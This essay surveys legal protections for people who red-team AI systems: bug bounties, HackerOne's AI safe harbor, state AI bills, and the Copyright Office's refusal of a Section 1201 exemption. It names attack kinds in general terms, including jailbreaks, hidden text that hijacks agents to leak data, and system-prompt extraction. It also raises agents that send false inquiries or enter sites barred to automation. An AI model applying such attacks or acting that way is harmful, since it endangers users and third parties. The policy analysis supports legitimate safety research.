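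Coordinated disclosure is also harder when one flaw affects several companies' products. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, may work on models from competing developers. The survey found little evidence that developers pass such reports to one another, so the finder has to notify each of them. FLARE-AI, the tool the group built in response, produces one standard report from as few as six answers and can send it to many recipients. It refers people who find child sexual abuse material to other channels, because even submitting the evidence may be a crime. The group tested prototypes with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

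Auditors face a different legal risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent firms examine the leading developers' systems and internal records. These auditors would have the company's permission, so they would have less reason to fear accusations of unauthorized access. But a developer might sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, so a small auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

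The paper recommends safe harbors that protect auditors and independent researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. To qualify, they would have to follow disclosed rules of engagement, disclose flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about immunity than the 2024 group. They warn of a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that fell within the scope of the audit. They suggest that developers could start with contractual promises without waiting for legislation.

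### HackerOne's requests and its AI safe harbor

The bug bounty company HackerOne first tried to extend the government's protection with its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), which asked the Justice Department to cover good-faith testing of AI for bias, toxic content, misinformation and other failures outside security. The department had just supported a copyright exemption for research into AI bias, but the Copyright Office later refused it. HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, repeated the request and said that the government had not acted on it.

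The charging policy's separate rule on terms of service already gives AI testers some protection. A tester who uses her own account to ask a public chatbot questions that its terms forbid is unlikely to face federal charges, at least until the company tells her to stop. The extension would matter most to testers who continue after such a warning or get past a technical barrier to study a model's behavior.

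On January 20, 2026, HackerOne launched a standard promise for AI research. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reported that Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, thought industry had to lay the groundwork without further guidance from the department. HackerOne's guidance describes good-faith AI research as the study of behavior that includes unintended outputs, ways around safety measures and failures of robustness. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts the promise treats such research as authorized and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

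The announcement does not mention account suspensions, the problem that the technical safe harbor was meant to solve. Adopting the promise does not widen a program's scope. Companies also have to opt in to it, which they do not have to do for the security version. HackerOne again relies on common practice to settle disputes over good faith. This is less helpful for AI, where the 2024 group found that researchers disagree even about whether to notify a company before publishing.

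HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor. Anthropic is a customer, but its old disclosure program closed to new reports in May 2026. HackerOne's record for that program shows the security safe harbor as in force and leaves the field for the AI version empty. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the idea. It sells AI red teaming and offers the safe harbor to its customers, so a company that decides to welcome outside testers is a potential buyer of its services.

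### What the leading developers offer now

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security and safety. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that covers some model behavior, mainly in agents (AI systems that take actions for a user). For example, it accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, but many findings of bias would not meet those conditions.

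OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but only from people it has selected. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward in its private biology program to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its entire biosafety challenge. Applicants who are accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company also chooses the members of its red-teaming network and, as Johnson noted, commissions their work. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

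Anthropic limits its main bounty to its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by its models. It asks people who find such problems to report them by email, but that request does not by itself permit anyone to look for them. Under its old disclosure program, Anthropic (2026) promised not to sue over research that followed its policy, but the policy did not cover "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Under the main bounty, Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether research was done in good faith, the wording that the 2024 group had criticized.

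Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks through separate programs. In 2024 it offered invited testers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, and it later raised the maximum to $25,000, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Alongside its model Fable 5, it also launched a program in which security researchers can submit jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks.

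Google accepts reports about its AI products through a form. According to Longpre and colleagues, the company defines four categories of prompt attack, covers three of them in its bug bounty, and directs complaints about content to other channels.

All three companies have therefore extended their bounties beyond conventional security, mostly to attacks that a malicious user could carry out. The bounties do not clearly cover a researcher who wants to test a chatbot for discrimination, as Wilson and Mislove planned to test hiring sites.

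### State bills on AI-assisted security research

Recent state legislation has raised a separate question about people who use an AI model to test another system. In August 2026, disclose.io, the project that publishes standard safe harbor terms, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), found that the bills regulate large developers and create no new offense for researchers. But none contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses a model.

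Some proposed AI laws may lead developers to refuse to help security testers. A Michigan bill, for instance, would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no exception for a tester whom the target has hired. The bills concern disasters, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far beyond the scale of ordinary security testing. But a legal duty to reduce the risk gives developers another reason to block any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

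Connecticut's law is the most favorable to researchers. It counts access to a computer, system or network as a cyberattack only if the person lacked or exceeded authorization and the access corrupted data or a system or made either unavailable. If a hospital hires someone to attack its network and she uses a model to do it, her work is not a cyberattack under the law, and the model's developer need not count it among the risks it plans for. The developer may still treat her authorized test as misuse and refuse to help, because the law does not forbid this. The definition also does not protect someone who tests the model itself for bias or harmful answers, because it covers only attacks on computer systems.

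## Where AI testing differs from security research

Supporters of protection for AI testers have argued the comparison with security research in a formal proceeding once, in the Copyright Office's 2024 rulemaking on Section 1201. The Office accepted much of what they said about the value of the research but refused the exemption they sought.

### The 2024 petition

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He did not propose wording for the rule or take part in the public hearing. Four other groups largely took over the case: HackerOne; the Hacking Policy Council, which advocates for security research; a group of academics that included Longpre; and OpenPolicy, represented by Amit Elazari of disclose.io. They widened the request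 from bias to AI trustworthiness research, which also covers failures such as toxic content and copyright infringement.

They also copied the security exemption's condition that the researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have the operator's authorization. But they were complaining that operators refused to allow the research, so an exemption that required the operator's consent would not have helped.

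The supporters' evidence was mainly that researchers had lost accounts. Deng and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots for their paper *Masterkey*, left Baidu's Ernie out of the main study partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. The other main example was Southen's bans from Midjourney. The supporters also said that fear of liability under Section 1201 discouraged research in general.

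John Lynch, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Office in April 2024, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. The Office summarized both letters as stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy described them as calling for specific legal protections. Even if the Center's description is right, Lynch's support concerned copyright law and did not extend the department's CFAA charging policy to AI testers. Later that year, the Center reported that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

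NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, supported an exemption and wanted to drop the condition about acquisition or authorization. But it thought Section 1201 covered only one of the methods under discussion, which was using a jailbreak to extract a chatbot's system prompt. Developers often give a chatbot these hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them, and NTIA considered extracting them with a jailbreak to be circumvention of an access control.

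The opponents were the app developers' trade association ACT, a coalition called Joint Creators II, and the two bodies responsible for the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The two disc bodies feared that a broad exemption would let people break the encryption on films, because manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions. ACT said the supporters had set no limits on what counted as research. Joint Creators II argued that the supporters had not identified a digital lock that blocked them, and that their real obstacle was the platforms' terms of use.

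### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, agreed that trustworthiness research was valuable and probably fair use. She limited her analysis to generative AI that companies run as an online service, because the supporters had given no example of Section 1201 hindering research on anything else.

She then concluded that Section 1201 did not cause the harm. She reasoned that companies were stopping the research by controlling accounts on their own servers, which they could do with or without the copyright law. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

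Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. She considered three barriers:

- **Logins.** A password check is a typical access control, and hacking past one could violate Section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban signs in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
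- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who programs her software to wait between requests is complying with the limit. The supporters also mentioned switching between internet addresses, but Perlmutter saw little evidence that this bypassed an effective control.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** A user needs no key to get past a chatbot's filters or safety training, since a nearly unlimited variety of ordinary prompts already gets through. The system appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other text.

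There was also little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred research. The supporters named no project that anyone had abandoned because of it. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his work, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim. Other researchers had tested ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard without reporting any trouble. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in full.

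The Hacking Policy Council treated the refusal as a partial win because it had asked the Office to confirm that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201. Harley Geiger, who had spoken for the council at the hearing, and Tanvi Chopra wrote for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that researchers threatened under Section 1201 may now have grounds to call the threat "bogus". They regretted that AI researchers still had no safe harbor and warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

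Their account is somewhat firmer than that of the Register of Copyrights. She found it "unlikely" that Section 1201 covered the methods described to her, but several times called the record thin. Her opinion would help a researcher in court, but a judge could disagree with it.

### The 2027 rulemaking

Perlmutter invited AI researchers to try again with better evidence, and the next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) set a petition deadline of August 24, 2026. On October 28 the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition. The exemption for good-faith security research is therefore likely to continue until October 2030, but its conditions would still exclude most people who test a hosted chatbot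 without permission.

The Office grouped that contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview of the cycle names only Class 8, on software repair, and does not show whether any of the others would cover AI research. Supporters of each class have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Supporters and neutral parties may reply by March 22. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, those seeking an exemption for it would normally have to wait for the following cycle.

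A new petition would also have to show that Section 1201 itself causes the harm to researchers. Its supporters would need evidence of a researcher who gave up a project for fear of Section 1201, or of a research method that clearly breaks a digital lock. More examples of suspended accounts would not be enough, because the Office has already attributed that harm to the platforms.

### One bias test under each set of rules

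Suppose a paying user wants to know whether a chatbot gives different housing advice to people of different races. She asks it hundreds of times where a family with a certain income should look for an apartment, changing only the family's race. The terms of service forbid attempts to elicit discriminatory answers. The company notices the pattern and bans her, and she opens a second account to finish the study.

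Under the CFAA, a researcher who tests an AI system through her own account is fairly safe until the company bans her. Her account is valid, and after *Van Buren*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not a violation, although the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make part of a computer off-limits. Opening a second account after the ban is riskier. *Sandvig* supports her, because anyone can sign up and she bypasses no password check. But the Ninth Circuit's decision against Power Ventures supports the company, because it has told her to stop using a service that requires a login.

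The Justice Department's charging policy also protects her more before the ban than after it. At first she has only broken the terms of a service open to the public, which the department does not prosecute. If the company clearly told her in its notice not to return, prosecutors may treat the second account as unauthorized access. She would then have to rely on the policy's separate instruction that prosecutors decline cases about good-faith security research, and biased housing advice is hard to describe as a security flaw. Someone who returned after a ban to check whether the chatbot leaked other customers' data would have a much better claim to that protection.

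Section 1201 probably does not apply. She used her own credentials both times and typed ordinary questions, so by the Register's reasoning she did not circumvent anything and does not need an exemption.

A vulnerability disclosure policy would help only if it covered bias, and most do not. If the company had adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research and put the chatbot in scope, her testing would count as authorized. That would remove most of the risk under the CFAA, but the company could still close her account.

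Contract law gives her the least protection. She broke the terms during the first round of questions, and probably again by returning after a ban. Her good intentions are not a defense. The company might not sue, since a few hundred questions cost it little, but hiQ's defeat shows that a company can win on a contract claim even when its CFAA claim is doubtful. The company can also close her second account without going to court, which would leave her study unfinished.

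### Testing on the company's servers

A researcher who damages a router she bought bears the loss, but a hosted chatbot runs on the developer's computers, and each answer costs the developer money. Perlmutter wrote that she would have had "significant reservations" about an exemption intended mainly for servers that researchers have no legal right to access. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and whether the cost of heavy use would make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

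The developer can also change an AI model while it is being tested. The academic researchers complained to the Copyright Office that companies withdraw models or change them without notice during a test, and sometimes cut off previously available technical data, such as the raw scores behind a model's choice of words. A router's manufacturer cannot easily alter a device that a researcher keeps offline.

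Supporters can reply that security researchers routinely test websites on other people's servers, with protection from bug bounties. This is a good answer to the claim that remote testing is too dangerous to protect. But bounties depend on the company's consent, which AI testers often lack. The precedent therefore better supports asking developers for promises about accounts, as Longpre and colleagues did, than an exemption that lets testers in against the developer's will.

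Models that anyone can download avoid the problem, and the Register found no sign that Section 1201 had hindered research on them. But they are an imperfect substitute for hosted chatbots, whose answers also depend on filters and hidden instructions. A bias test on a downloaded model may not reveal how the commercial product treats a family looking for an apartment.

### Whether bias is a security flaw

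NTIA suggested that if the Office would not grant a new exemption, it could interpret the existing security exemption to cover some AI trustworthiness research. NTIA reasoned that a biased or infringing output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability" whose correction makes the system safer. The Register declined because nobody had formally asked to expand the existing exemption, she was not sure the evidence would have supported doing so, and its condition about acquisition or authorization would have excluded most of the researchers anyway.

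NTIA's reading also goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. Under it, almost any defect that someone might want to correct could count as a security flaw, and the limit that made the original exemption acceptable would lose much of its effect.

The supporters had better evidence in how researchers work. *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreaks, tested prompts against 13 kinds of request that OpenAI prohibited, including malware, hate speech, fraud and legal advice. The Register observed that the techniques and reporting did not vary meaningfully with the subject, so she was willing to treat trustworthiness research as a single category. It would be odd to protect testers when they ask for malware but not when they use the same method to ask for hate speech.

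Bias and harmful content are harder to judge than most security flaws. A tester can prove that a login page is insecure by getting past it. Whether housing advice is biased depends on which answers she compares and how large a difference she thinks matters, and the Register noted that deciding what content is undesirable is "inherently subjective". This difficulty should not decide who gets protection, because the existing rules depend on a researcher's purpose and conduct and do not require her findings to be correct. But it does make a research purpose easier to fake. Almost anyone caught breaking a chatbot's rules could claim to have been studying it, so a plan written before the test would be more important evidence here than in security research.

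### Flaws that have no clean fix

The usual 90-day disclosure deadline suits a vendor that can fix its code and release an update. But AI safeguards often work statistically, so a developer may only be able to make a failure rarer. In a test cited by The Register, Nvidia's *NeMo Guardrails* filters blocked 97 to 99 percent of the harmful requests in a sample of 200, along with 2 to 5 percent of the helpful ones. A developer could probably block more harmful requests by making the filters stricter, but this would annoy more legitimate users.

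Repairs to a model may not last. Qi and colleagues found that customers can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by training it further on harmless examples. Publishing a flaw may also expose other developers whose models share it, even if the researcher told one developer and waited 90 days.

Supporters can answer that a disclosure deadline applies whether or not the flaw is fixed, and that a developer that cannot fully fix a flaw has no better claim to keep it secret indefinitely. A researcher could publish how often a safeguard fails and withhold the prompts that defeat it. Researchers have little reason to delay publishing many findings of bias, because reporting that a chatbot steers Black families away from certain neighborhoods gives an attacker almost nothing to use.

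The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that a 2015 federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, broadly protects organizations that exchange information for cybersecurity purposes. It is less clear whether the law also protects companies that share reports about discrimination or toxic content.

### Requests that look like misuse

A security tester can often limit the damage from a test more easily than an AI tester can. If she finds an exposed customer database, she can stop after opening one record. An AI tester who asks a model how to make a weapon may receive the dangerous information in the first successful answer. Both fields have trouble telling researchers from criminals, because a request for working malware can have the same wording from either, and a security researcher's probe can look exactly like the start of an attack.

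Supporters mainly respond by pointing to the advance registration that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Registration would help with the most dangerous subjects but seems excessive for the housing test, which at worst produces bad advice. A company could reasonably demand more from people who test for weapons than from people who test for bias, but a single rule for all "harmful output" would treat them alike.

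Publication raises the same concern. The researchers whose work the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed had taken precautions, such as adding warnings, printing only a few examples and shortening or removing harmful answers. These precautions resemble responsible disclosure in security, but other scientists cannot easily check a result if researchers withhold the prompts that produced it.

### Deployed chatbots and agents

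A developer's permission may not cover everyone whose system is involved in a test. In 2024, HackerOne raised one version of this problem, in which a business builds a service on a developer's model and the developer may welcome bias research while the business does not. Someone who tests a landlord's chatbot, for example, might have the model developer's permission and still break the landlord's terms. The Register found no evidence in the submissions of how often this happens.

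Agents make the problem worse because they act outside the conversation. If the housing researcher tested an agent that contacts landlords, the agent might send false inquiries to real people or enter a site that forbids automated access. The developer can promise not to sue her over its own systems, but it cannot waive the landlords' rights. A July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is one example of this risk to third parties.

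Bug bounties have the same limit, as supporters can point out, but there a human tester usually chooses when to follow a flaw into another company's system. An AI agent given a broad task may make that choice itself. To meet the existing condition that research be designed to avoid harm, researchers would then need more preparation, such as building imitation websites and having colleagues play landlords. These precautions protect outsiders but may hide failures that occur only when an agent deals with real websites and landlords.
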